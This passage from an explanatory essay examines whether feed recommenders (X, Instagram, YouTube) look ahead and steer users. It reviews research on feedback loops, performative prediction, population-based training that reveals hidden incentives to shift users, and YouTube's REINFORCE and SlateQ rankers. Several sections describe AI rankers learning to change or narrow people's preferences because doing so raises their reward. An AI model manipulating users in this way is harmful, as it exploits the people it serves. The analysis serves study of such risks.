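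The weights also change often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, tracked the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August through −47.52, −52.272 and −53.07 to −55.72 in early December. The first two increases are exactly 10% and the last is 5%, which looks like staff trying round steps. Over the same period the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the "not interested" weight fell from about 86 times the size of the like weight to about 79 times. Mick also found that X now looks up labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, predicted replies do not count toward the ranking of a post labeled as fishing for them, but one switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the penalty is active.

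The code does not include X's reasons for these changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company tunes the weights to bring people back over several weeks. Later evidence on A/B tests is relevant to how much such tuning adds.

Published code also has gaps. In 2023 Twitter withheld its trained models and the data behind them on privacy grounds, and kept the weights in a separate file because it adjusted them often. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release "highly redacted" but saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. The August 2026 release is much fuller, but its omissions include the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model and the method for building a user's action history, according to *What's missing*, an unsigned guide to the release.

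These gaps matter because a prediction's name does not establish what the model learned to predict. Changing the training target, as Ie and colleagues did at YouTube, could make X's ranker far-sighted without altering the weighted sum. Antipov reports that the August release includes the code X uses to train Phoenix, which makes a hidden long-term target less likely, but outsiders can run that code only on synthetic data. On the available evidence, X's ranker is short-sighted.

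Instagram is a partial exception. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists the significant predictions behind the feed of posts from accounts a person follows. Nearly all concern immediate reactions, such as skipping a post, turning on the sound or sending it to a friend. One estimates how likely the first post is to keep the user in the feed for the rest of the session, using signals that include how long the user stayed in the feed after viewing that post. This prediction goes beyond the next reaction by crediting the first post with what happens later in the visit, but it applies only to that post and only until the session ends.

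### What low hit rates show

Narayanan reports hit rates under 1% on most platforms, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that recommenders control their users. He blames the low rates on the unpredictability of people, not on bad algorithms. The algorithms also have plenty of data. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records of more than half a million videos.

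The rates count against the stronger versions of Russell's story. If feeds had spent years making people easier to predict, one might expect more than one in a hundred of the posts they show to draw a response. But a hit rate is a poor measure of predictability, because it also depends on how often people respond at all. A user who ignores every post is perfectly predictable and has a hit rate of zero. The rate also doesn't show how much a ranker contributes. If random posts drew a response one time in a thousand and ranked posts one time in a hundred, the ranker would have increased engagement tenfold.

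Small differences in engagement also add up across an audience. When one of a creator's posts is 10% more engaging than another, Narayanan writes, the recommendations compound the difference over time, and the more engaging post might end up with a hundred times the reach. He considers this power over an audience sometimes dangerous, though the system doesn't have to plan for any particular reader to have it.

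### Whether changing people would pay

Another objection is that today's recommenders probably don't learn to change their users, even though a sufficiently sophisticated one would. Changing what someone wants is difficult, and any gain from it would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. It would also be too small to detect amid the random variation in their behavior.

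A system that counts clicks over a whole month does not always do best by matching the user's present tastes. Suppose a feed can show a post that the user has a 2% chance of clicking, or one with a 1% chance that also makes the user slightly more likely to click on every later post. Showing the second post loses 0.01 expected clicks. If the user sees 200 posts a day for the next 30 days and clicks on 1% of them, that makes 60 clicks, so a lasting increase of one part in 6,000 in the click rate would make up for that loss.

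Noise is a harder problem, because a company would need about 56 billion impressions in each of two groups to detect an increase that small with a standard statistical test (5% significance, 80% power). At 6,000 impressions per person, that is about nine million users per group for a month, assuming every click is independent. The real number is higher because users differ from one another in lasting ways. The test would also compare only two kinds of post, while a feed chooses among billions of individual posts.

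Larger effects would be much easier to detect. Detecting a rise in the click rate from 1% to 1.1% takes about 160,000 impressions per group. One person would need more than two years to supply that many, but 800 people could do it in a day. It is therefore possible to predict individuals poorly and still know well what influences people on average.

A study of nearly 5,000 X users, summarized in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), suggests that turning on the For You feed may shift political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the effect persists after people return to a chronological feed. This does not establish whether the shift increased engagement on X. Even if it did, a ranker trained on immediate reactions would not have learned to optimize for the shift.

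## The case that short-sighted models can still steer users

Russell and his critics both ask whether the ranking model plans ahead. On a third view, this matters less than it seems, because a model that counts only the next click can still change its users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that in choosing a recommender, a company also chooses, knowingly or not, how the feed will affect its users' state of mind. A myopic ranker can steer people by learning from behavior it caused, or by rewarding creators for a certain kind of post. A company can also choose between versions of the ranker based on their later effects.

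### Learning from behavior the model caused

A ranker can reinforce a user's interests without looking ahead. Suppose a feed learns that someone likes cooking videos and shows more of them. If watching them makes the person more interested in cooking, the next round of training data will contain stronger evidence of that interest, and the feed will show even more cooking videos.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) gives the conditions under which such a loop drives a user's interest to extremes. It represents interest in an item by a number μ, which is negative for dislike. Interest is *weakly degenerate* if it keeps getting farther from its starting point than ever before, even if it returns in between, and *strongly degenerate* if it moves away for good. Weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has a chance of rising further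 when it is above some level, and of falling further when it is below that level. This is easy to satisfy, since even an interest that usually returns to normal will move very far away given endless time. Strong degeneracy also requires that once interest is extreme, it steadily becomes more extreme on average.

They then simulated a user and a recommender that shows five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user clicks an item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click changes μ by δ, and not clicking changes it by −δ. Each item has its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. A click therefore raises the user's interest for about half the items and lowers it for the rest, as when a joke gets less funny with repetition.

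Two of the five recommenders have complete information about the user. The myopic "Oracle" shows the five items the user likes most at the moment. The "Optimal Oracle" shows the five items with the highest δ, which gets the most clicks in the long run. The user's tastes changed fastest under the Optimal Oracle, followed by the Oracle, two bandits that had to learn from clicks, and random choice. All except random choice quickly narrowed the user's interests to a handful of items that became more appealing with exposure.

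The Oracle reaches this outcome because items that the user tires of drop out of the top five and others replace them, until every slot holds an item that the user likes more each time they see it. The far-sighted version reaches the same kind of outcome sooner. Accuracy does not prevent the drift, because ranking items by the user's exact current tastes reinforces those tastes efficiently. A little random noise in the Oracle's ranking sped up the drift, since it sometimes brought in items with faster-growing appeal, but more noise slowed it down.

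When the pool of items grew in proportion to time, the drift stopped under both bandits but not under either oracle. Real feeds receive new posts constantly, but an "item" in this model can also be a whole category such as cooking, and new categories appear much less often. The simulation also assumes users whose tastes keep drifting, so even random recommendations eventually move them. It therefore provides evidence about what speeds up drift but doesn't test whether real tastes behave this way.

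### Where retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a more general theory of models that influence what they predict. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Here the data depend on the model, so D(θ) stands for the data that appear after a company deploys a model with parameters θ. Retraining then repeats one step:

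θ(next) = the θ that minimizes the average loss on D(θ(current))

A model is *performatively stable* if this step leaves it unchanged, so it is the best fit to the data it helped to produce. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that other model would help to produce. Finding the optimum requires accounting for how a different model would change people.

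Their example of a biased coin also applies to a feed. Suppose a user clicks a sports video with probability ½ + μ + εθ and a news video with probability ½ − μ − εθ, where μ is the user's own leaning toward sports, θ is the leaning the model predicts, and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the user. Each retraining with squared-error loss sets θ to μ + εθ. If μ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and θ starts at 0, retraining moves θ to 0.1, then 0.12, then 0.124, and it converges to 0.125.

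| Case | θ | Predicted clicks on sports | Actual clicks on sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence (ε = 0) | μ = 0.100 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Stable point | μ/(1 − ε) = 0.125 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Performative optimum | μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.167 | 66.7% | 63.3% |

The optimal model exaggerates the user's leaning. The exaggeration makes its predictions less accurate, but it also pushes the user toward more predictable behavior, and the net effect is a slightly lower average loss (0.2333 instead of 0.2344). Retraining does not find this strategy because each round treats the data as given. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call fitting the current data *learning* and moving people toward more convenient data *steering*. Retraining involves only learning, yet the user in the example still ends up clicking sports more often than they otherwise would.

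The company could not detect this from data collected at the stable point, because predictions and clicks agree perfectly there. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers for this reason.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is strongly convex and otherwise well behaved, and if people respond only weakly to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, all stable points and optima lie close together, so deliberate steering would gain little over plain retraining. The loss functions of large neural networks are not strongly convex, so the guarantee does not cover them.

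Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that even strong influence need not be destructive. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and gives videos with high predictions more prominence, which raises their actual watch time. Let s be the watch time that a video would earn on its own merits, and b the extra minutes it gains per predicted minute. If b is below 1, repeated retraining settles at a prediction of

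s / (1 − b)

If b is the same for every video, all predictions grow by the same factor and the ranking still follows merit. Hardt proves that, with a penalty on large predictions, this holds no matter how strong the influence is.

The ranking can be wrong if promotion increases watch time more for some videos than for others. Suppose video A would earn 10 minutes without promotion and has b = 0.2, while video B would earn 8 minutes and has b = 0.5. Retraining settles at 12.5 minutes for A and 16 for B, so B ranks higher even though people would have spent longer on A without promotion.

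Most of this theory assumes that people have no memory, so the same model always produces the same data. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) notes this limit and adds that the theory leaves out how predictions become recommendations. People's tastes do depend on their past, so the kind of drift that Jiang and colleagues describe may never settle.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, observed a loop of this kind on a major short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave a random group of users a feed that ranked videos of celebrities urging people to go to sleep more highly. These users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and part of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended. According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had rarely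 shown celebrity content to some of these users, so it had little chance to learn that they liked it. Their responses to the campaign videos supplied that information, and the recommender went on to show them more such content.

The platform wanted people to use it less at night, so the increase cannot have been the purpose of the campaign. Luo and colleagues think the recommender discovered tastes people already had. If so, the loop changed people's habits for weeks without necessarily changing their tastes.

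### Creators who adapt to the ranker

A ranker also influences the people who make the posts. Creators can plan months ahead even when the ranker is short-sighted, and they have good reason to find out which posts it ranks highly.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models content creation as a game. Each creator decides how much to invest in quality, which users like, and in gaming tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less investment. The platform considers one recommendation at a time, showing each user the most engaging post that the user would still be willing to consume.

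In equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy, better posts tend to contain more tricks. Immorlica and colleagues found the same correlation in Twitter data. Users leave a post that is all tricks, but they tolerate more tricks in a better post, and competition pushes creators to add as many as users will tolerate. Users can therefore end up worse off than if the platform had chosen at random among acceptable posts. Total engagement can also be lower than under a ranker that rewards quality alone, so a ranker that maximizes engagement on the existing posts can reduce it once creators respond.

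How quickly a platform learns also affects how much effort creators make. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* models creators who weigh today's effort against future recommendations. If the platform updates its estimates slowly, a good post today barely improves a creator's exposure tomorrow and is not worth the work. Under two standard learning algorithms with typical settings, effort falls toward zero over time. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues show that a platform can prevent this by punishing creators whose quality drops. However, creators in the model commit to all their posts in advance, whereas real creators adjust as they go.

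Creators' adaptation can also improve what people see. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), the platform shows some viewers content that is not quite worth their time, and the extra attention gives creators a reason to make better content for viewers who value it more. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) finds that a platform can trade some immediate user satisfaction for more active creators by exploring more. All of these results concern the supply of posts. They show how a myopic ranker can change everything a person can see on a platform, but not that the person's tastes change in response.

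### Adding a horizon from outside

A company can also keep whichever version of a model does best over time, which may give a short-sighted model a longer effective horizon. Krueger and colleagues tested this idea directly. They distinguish whether an incentive is present, whether it is revealed to the learner, and whether the learner *pursues* it by behaving in the rewarded way. For example, if some types of user are easier for a feed's model to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive away the difficult ones, but it is hidden from a myopic learner. Selecting among versions of the model might reveal the incentive, but the learner might still not pursue it if working out which recommendations drive people away is too hard.

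To make failures easy to interpret, Krueger and colleagues designed two tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if its prediction for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error on the current step and removes the first number's variance on the next. This lowers the total error over many steps if that variance is above 0.25, but it never lowers the error within one step.

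The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step, but a learner that always defects averages −½, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The learner uses REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so it should learn to defect.

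Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval of a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. It also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, learners often began to sacrifice present reward for later reward, even though the loss and the discount factor had not changed.

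This happened even with an interval of one step, so a longer time scale cannot explain it. This is likely because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −½. Selecting on a single step's reward can therefore favor habitual cooperators.

Two control experiments separated these explanations. In one, an outer loop adjusted the learners to maximize their summed reward over the whole interval, and cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. In the other, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop still ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. It had learned from a history in which cooperation usually followed earlier cooperation. A discount factor of 0 therefore does not guarantee myopic behavior. However, the Q-learning result depended on a specially chosen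 starting state and an artificial first memory, without which the learner always defected.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves every learner to another copy of the environment at each step, so that the benefit of any investment goes to the next learner to arrive. This brought non-myopic behavior close to its ordinary level in both tests, although with ten learners and an interval of one step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

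### A toy news feed

The same paper applies population-based training to a simulated news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, and more loyal types of user arrive more often. A small neural network predicts which type of article the user will pick, and the feed puts one type at the top. The user then becomes more interested in that type of article. Loyalty among users of the same type rises or falls depending on how much they like the top article.

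Krueger and colleagues ran 20 learners, each with its own copy of the feed, and replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate every 10 steps. They repeated the experiment 20 times with and without the copying. With copying, predictions became accurate sooner, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user.

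The copying led to more drift than ordinary training at the same accuracy only when the learners were more than about 60% accurate. At low accuracy, it led to less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The 60% threshold is a poor guide to real feeds, because random guessing among ten article types is already right about 10% of the time.

This experiment is closer to Russell's mechanism than the simulated political feed of Kasirzadeh and Evans, because selection favors learners whose users are predictable, not just those whose users click often. But a learner can gain accuracy by losing users who are hard to predict, without changing anyone's mind. The experiment's simulation also shifts users by design, even without population-based training, so the experiment measures only how much selection adds to that shift. The pattern held as long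 as the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

Here, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift with population-based training, and it made learning harder without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies of the feed diverge as their users change, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another.

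### How closely companies resemble the experiment

Population-based training selects much more forcefully than a company's product tests, though they look like the same process. In the toy feed, it replaced 4 of 20 learners every 10 steps, or 120 in the first 300 steps. Because it copies learned parameters, any quirk that happens to shift users in a useful way spreads directly. Krueger and colleagues contrast this with methods such as Bayesian optimization, which choose only settings. Meta's automated tuning of its value model is also weaker in this way, because it chooses only settings.

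Company experiments are also noisy. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven improvements to a main YouTube surface. Their effects on a YouTube-wide metric ranged from −0.02% to +0.06%, and for three of the seven the margin of error included zero. Even so, these and similar changes on average did better on that metric than 64% of the launches engineers made by hand over six months. Tests of this precision would not detect a change in users' tastes that raised the metric by 0.01%, but a change that raised it by 0.06% could decide a launch.

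People have traditionally decided what to test, which limits the search to ideas that occur to them. The system that Wang and colleagues describe weakens this limit. Language-model agents write changes to the ranker, train the new versions and run live tests, at a rate of roughly 100 experiments a week compared with between one and ten by hand. People supply the initial idea and review the results. The system has two levels:

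inner level: train the ranker to fit a proxy reward, given a configuration

outer level: choose the configuration that gives the best delayed business metrics

The configuration includes the reward. In one case, engineers had spent several months without finding reward settings that improved both of their target metrics. The agents then adjusted four reward settings in two weeks, guided only by live results.

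The system Wang and colleagues describe comes closer to the experiments of Krueger and colleagues, but there are important differences. Its agents change code and settings instead of copying trained networks, and the YouTube ranker already uses reinforcement learning, so it is not a purely myopic model with a horizon added from outside. Wang and colleagues also do not report whether any winning change altered what users like. Faster testing makes selection for such a change more plausible, but so far the direct evidence comes from toy environments.

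### Drift without an incentive

Manipulation, as defined earlier, is influence that a system exerts *because* it raises the system's reward. The myopic Oracle of Jiang and colleagues ranks items by current interest and would follow the same rule if showing an item had no effect on the user, so it doesn't meet this definition. The same holds for a model that engineers simply retrain on new clicks.

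A ranker with no incentive to change users will not learn to work around a remedy. If engineers add exploration or fresh items to slow the drift in users' preferences, training does not favor other ways of restoring that drift. A system that is rewarded for changing users, however, still benefits from any method the engineers have not blocked.

Selection by an outer loop, in which a company chooses which version of a ranker to keep, is harder to classify. The ranker itself may be myopic, but if the company keeps a version because its effects on users improve the company's metrics, those effects persist because they are rewarded. The company and its recommender together then meet the reward condition, even if no employee knows why that version performed better.

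Drift can still harm people even if nobody intended it, and a popular feed can narrow the interests of millions of people at once. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose estimating such changes before deployment, using a user model trained on past interactions. A company could then compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", such as how people's tastes would develop without interference from the recommender.

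Keeping everyone's tastes fixed would be a poor solution. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive to change people is different from adding an incentive to keep them the same, which would also discourage changes that come from good evidence. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) suggests asking people what they want their preferences to become. Someone who wants to develop a taste for jazz may welcome a feed that helps, but would probably object if the feed also encouraged a taste for gambling videos.

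## How far ahead YouTube's recommender looks

YouTube has the best-documented shift of any large feed from predicting users' reactions to using reinforcement learning. Engineers at YouTube and Google have published papers describing its methods, rewards and many live tests, although they usually don't disclose the discount factor and some other settings. The papers give a fair idea of how closely a recommender with billions of users resembles the far-sighted optimizer in Russell's argument.

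### From clicks to watch time and satisfaction

Until 2012, YouTube's algorithm aimed for views by showing people videos they were likely to click on. Kevin Roose's *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (New York Times, 2019) reports that creators inflated their view counts with exaggerated titles and salacious thumbnails, and that YouTube responded in March 2012 by giving more weight to watch time. Within weeks, total watch time was growing even as views fell.

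By 2016, YouTube's engineers were describing a ranker built around expected watch time, which is roughly

expected watch time = P(click) · expected minutes watched after a click

Suppose 10% of the people shown a video with a misleading title click it and watch for one minute on average, while 4% click an honest one and watch for six. A ranker that counts clicks puts the misleading video first. One that counts expected watch time puts the honest video first, with 0.24 minutes per person shown the video against 0.10. This measure penalizes clickbait, but it counts only time spent on the recommended video. By adopting it, YouTube changed the reward but extended the horizon only from the click to the end of the video.

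In 2019, another paper from YouTube described a system that predicted signs of satisfaction, such as likes, in addition to clicks and watch time. Wu and colleagues cite both papers for the stage at which a single "multitask" network makes such predictions for every candidate. The additional predictions did not make the system look further ahead either. In the same year, Ie and colleagues described YouTube's production ranker as myopic because it scored videos by their predicted immediate engagement.

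### The REINFORCE recommender

YouTube began using reinforcement learning in its candidate generators before the end of 2018. Chen and colleagues built a model that adapts REINFORCE to a catalog of millions of videos.

A neural network reads the user's history in order and turns it into a list of numbers s, which represents the user's current interests. Each video a has its own list of numbers v(a). The better the two match, the more likely the policy is to pick the video:

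π(a | s) = exp(s · v(a)) / (sum of exp(s · v(b)) over all videos b)

The model then learns from logs of what YouTube recommended and what users did. A recommended video gets no credit if the user did not click it, and otherwise gets credit for R(t), the discounted sum of its own reward and the rewards that followed over the next 4 to 10 hours.

To raise the expected total, training follows the policy gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters increase reward fastest. REINFORCE estimates it as

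sum over logged choices of R(t) · ∇ log π(a(t) | s(t))

where ∇ log π is the direction that makes the logged choice more likely. A video that came before a whole evening of viewing therefore gets a bigger push than one that came before a single short clip. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, pushing some videos up pushes others down.

The estimate is correct only if the policy being trained made the logged choices. Most of YouTube's logs come from older versions of the model and from other recommenders, so a video can collect many pushes just because those systems showed it often. Chen and colleagues give an example with ten items whose rewards run from 1 to 10 and a logging policy that favors the worst ones. Without a correction, each item's learned probability is proportional to its reward times its frequency in the logs. The best item gets a probability of 4.5%, the same as the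 worst, while two mediocre items have the highest, at 13.6% each.

The correction is to multiply each push by an importance weight,

π(a | s) / β(a | s)

where β is the probability that the older systems would have chosen the video. If they showed it to 1% of users in a given state and the new policy would show it to 5%, each logged showing counts five times. YouTube could not record β directly, since many different systems had made the choices and some of them used no randomness. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second output of the same network to estimate it. They also capped the weight at about 20, because a rare video with one lucky outcome could otherwise dominate training. When they raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%.

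An exact correction would also have to reweight everything that happened after the recommendation, since the new policy would have made different recommendations then too. Multiplying so many ratios makes the estimates very unstable, so Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current recommendation. The model therefore has the same limit as Spotify's 60-day label. The later rewards in R(t) reflect what older recommenders showed, so the model does not learn to plan a sequence of its own recommendations.

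A further change reflects the fact that YouTube shows a page of videos at a time. If the system draws K videos independently from the policy, the probability that a given video appears at least once is

α = 1 − (1 − π)^K

What matters for the page is α, so training should push a video up only as long as this raises α. Differentiating α with respect to π gives the top-K multiplier,

λ = K · (1 − π)^(K−1)

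which Chen and colleagues apply to each push along with the importance weight. They used K = 16:

| Probability π of the video | Chance that it is on the page | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 0.08 |

With the multiplier, training raises the probability of a promising but neglected video almost 16 times as strongly. Once the video is nearly certain to appear, training stops raising its probability, so other videos can gain some. In a simulation with one item worth 10, another worth 9 and eight worth 1, training without the multiplier put almost all the probability on the best item, while training with it also left a good share for the second best.

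### What the live tests compared

Chen and colleagues tested these additions one after another on YouTube users, each time against the version then in use.

| Addition | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data from some randomized recommendations | +0.07% | not reported |
| Importance weight | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K multiplier | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The first gain came from giving randomized recommendations to only 5% of users. The importance weight had a clearer effect on which videos the model proposed than on how long people watched. The share of proposals from outside the most frequently proposed videos nearly tripled.

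None of these results measures the value of looking further ahead, because the old and new models in every test used the same reward function, which added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours. The gains come from better use of logged data and from choosing a better set of videos for a page. To test the horizon, Chen and colleagues would have needed a version that counted only the immediate reward, and they do not report one.

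The model was also only one of many candidate generators, and a ranker chose among the videos they produced. If that ranker was the myopic one Ie and colleagues describe, it scored every video on immediate appeal, including those the model had selected for their later benefits.

A window of four to ten hours is long enough to reward a video that starts an evening of viewing, but poorly suited to rewarding the gradual change in Russell's story. If a recommendation gave someone a new taste that made them watch slightly more every day for a month, and the extra viewing was spread evenly, a 10-hour window would include about 1.4% of it. The model could learn to cause such changes only if the recommendations that caused them also increased viewing on the same day.

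### The New York Times account of "Reinforce"

Most people who have heard of this system know it from Roose's article about Caleb Cain, a young man who spent years watching far-right videos on YouTube. Roose writes that YouTube's earlier neural networks tended to pigeonhole users, who eventually got bored, and that Google's researchers hoped to keep them on the site longer by steering them to other parts of it. He calls the resulting system, Reinforce, "a kind of long-term addiction machine" that predicts which recommendations will expand people's tastes and lead them to watch many more videos.

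His main evidence is a talk that Minmin Chen, the lead researcher, gave in February 2019. She called Reinforce YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said that it had raised views across the site by nearly 1%. She also said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state", rather than recommend what is familiar. YouTube confirmed that it used reinforcement learning but denied that this was its most successful change in two years. Its spokesman said the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by counteracting the system's bias toward popular content.

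The technical paper supports part of each account. YouTube's explanation fairly describes the importance weight, which reduces the advantage of videos that older systems showed often. It leaves out the reward, which credits a recommendation with the viewing that follows, as Roose says. But "long-term" suggests months, and the reward only counted viewing within a window shorter than a day.

Chen's remark is harder to interpret because "state" is a technical term in reinforcement learning for the model's summary of the situation. Moving users to a different state can mean as little as getting them to watch their first video about woodworking. But that summary mainly describes the user's interests, so the remark could still refer to an attempt to change them. In their paper, Chen and colleagues write that user preferences "are shifting all the time" and that their model tracks these shifts,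 but they do not report whether the model caused any of them.

The dates make it unlikely that Reinforce radicalized Cain, and Roose does not directly claim that it did. Cain got his first recommendation for a far-right creator in late 2014, and by Roose's account his transformation was complete on election night in November 2016. If Reinforce was the best launch of the two years before February 2019, it probably launched after that. In 2018, when Reinforce may well have been running, Cain's recommendations began to include the left-wing creators who helped change his mind again. One person's viewing history can't establish what effect the algorithm had in either direction, but Cain moved right while YouTube was using systems that predicted immediate engagement.

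YouTube's officials also denied that recommendations led people to more extreme content. They said internal tests had found the opposite, but declined to share the data. In an interview about his reporting, which WRAL TechWire summarized in *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019), Roose said the company's executives had been "cagey" about the subject.

### A direct test of a longer horizon

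Ie and colleagues ran a comparison that Reinforce lacked, testing a myopic version of YouTube's homepage ranker against a far-sighted one that used their method, SlateQ. The two versions differed only in how they estimated engagement, so any difference in results should come mainly from the horizon.

The new estimate can account for visits well beyond the next one, because the value it assigns to the next visit includes the value of the visit after that, and so on. Ie and colleagues limited each chain of visits to an undisclosed number of days.

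For three weeks, a small fraction of YouTube's users got recommendations from the new ranker. They spent more time per session engaging with videos than users of the highly tuned production model did, and the difference was consistent and statistically significant. Ie and colleagues show the size of the difference only in a chart. The extra engagement came mostly from videos near the top of the page, where the first three positions accounted for about 95% of all engagement.

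This is good evidence that a longer horizon can increase engagement on a real feed, but it does not show how. Engagement time would rise whether the ranker found videos that introduced people to a series they enjoyed, found videos that left them wanting more, or changed their tastes.

The SlateQ simulation is more informative on this point because it was designed to reward a recommender for changing what people like. Simulated users have interests in 20 topics, 14 with mostly poor videos and six with mostly good ones. Watching a video raises or lowers the user's interest in its topic, and more often raises it if they already like the topic. Each user starts with a limited amount of time, and good videos use up less of it, so users who come to prefer the better topics stay longer. Ie and colleagues write that they wanted to see how their methods "learn to influence user interests".

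The far-sighted recommenders led users to better videos. On a scale where the average topic is slightly below zero, the average quality of the videos watched was −0.59 with random recommendations, −0.55 with a myopic recommender, −0.39 with one-step improvement and −0.34 with Q-learning. These figures are for versions that fill the page by the same greedy rule.

Here the influence benefits users only because quality prolongs sessions in the simulation. The recommender is never rewarded for quality itself. If outrage prolonged sessions instead, the same method would reward the recommender for leading users toward outrage.

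### Rewards for satisfaction and return visits

Google's researchers next changed the REINFORCE recommender's objective. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) started from more than two million survey responses in which users of a large commercial platform, which the paper does not name, rated something they had recently watched or read from one to five. People who had finished the same share of an item often gave it very different ratings, so engagement alone was an incomplete measure of satisfaction.

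Survey responses are too rare to serve as a reward directly. Only about 2% of people answered, which left one rating for every several thousand engagement signals. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore trained part of the recommender's network to predict the probability that a user would have given four or five stars to each item they engaged with. The researchers multiplied the engagement reward by this probability, and set the reward to zero if the probability was below 0.75.

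Suppose a user watches video A for 10 minutes, with a 70% chance of being satisfied, and video B for 6 minutes, with a 90% chance. Multiplying minutes by probability gives A a reward of 7 and B a reward of 5.4. The cutoff reduces A's reward to 0 and leaves B's at 5.4. In live tests, multiplication alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. The version with the cutoff reduced unsatisfying engagement by 0.93% and increased satisfying engagement by 0.23% in a test that lasted over a month. Dislikes also fell by 1.11% and dismissals by 3.03%, although the satisfaction model used neither signal.

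A better reward of this kind doesn't lengthen the horizon, because the survey covers only one recently consumed item. The reward is also still a prediction. People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, a problem that *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, another Google paper, addresses for a similar system. People may also be satisfied with a video that is slowly changing their views. Cain told Roose that the far-right videos gave him a sense of belonging, so he might well have given them five stars.

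Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, addressed the long horizon more directly by trying to get people to visit more often over a period of months. The platform, which they describe only as serving billions of users, ran the REINFORCE recommender that Chen and colleagues had developed at YouTube. Of two million people who rarely visited, only 2.3% had become frequent visitors five months later, and those who did took about 15 weeks on average. Because this change is so rare and slow, it is hard to trace to any single recommendation.

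So Wang and colleagues looked for an earlier signal that could stand in for the later one. They measured several habits over the first four weeks and tested how well these predicted who would become a frequent visitor. In randomly chosen pairs of one future frequent visitor and one future infrequent visitor, the model ranked the frequent visitor higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people with similar amounts of initial activity, this fell to between 57% and 63%. Two of the most useful signals were how soon people returned to the homepage and how varied their topics were.

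They turned each signal into a multiplier on the recommender's existing reward. The one for variety is

R = R(original) · exp[ 5 · (D(after) − D(before)) ]

where D is the entropy of the topics a user has consumed over two weeks. Entropy is a measure of variety that is zero when everything falls under one topic and grows as consumption spreads over more of them. If someone has watched eight cooking videos and two about travel, a first music video raises D from 0.50 to 0.76 and multiplies the reward by about 3.7. A ninth cooking video lowers D slightly and multiplies the reward by about 0.88. The other surrogate gives a recommendation 11 times its usual reward if the user then comes back to the homepage within a set time and finds something they spend real time on.

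In live tests, the variety reward and the homepage reward both made people visit more often. With the variety reward, the increase grew as the test went on, and people consumed more and more topics. The homepage reward worked mainly on people who had rarely visited before.

The researchers studied a five-month outcome, identified habits that tend to precede it, and gave the recommender a much earlier reward for producing those habits, so the recommender does not have to look five months ahead. A company can use this method to build what it knows about the long run into a reward that arrives quickly, as Facebook tried to do with its hand-set weights.

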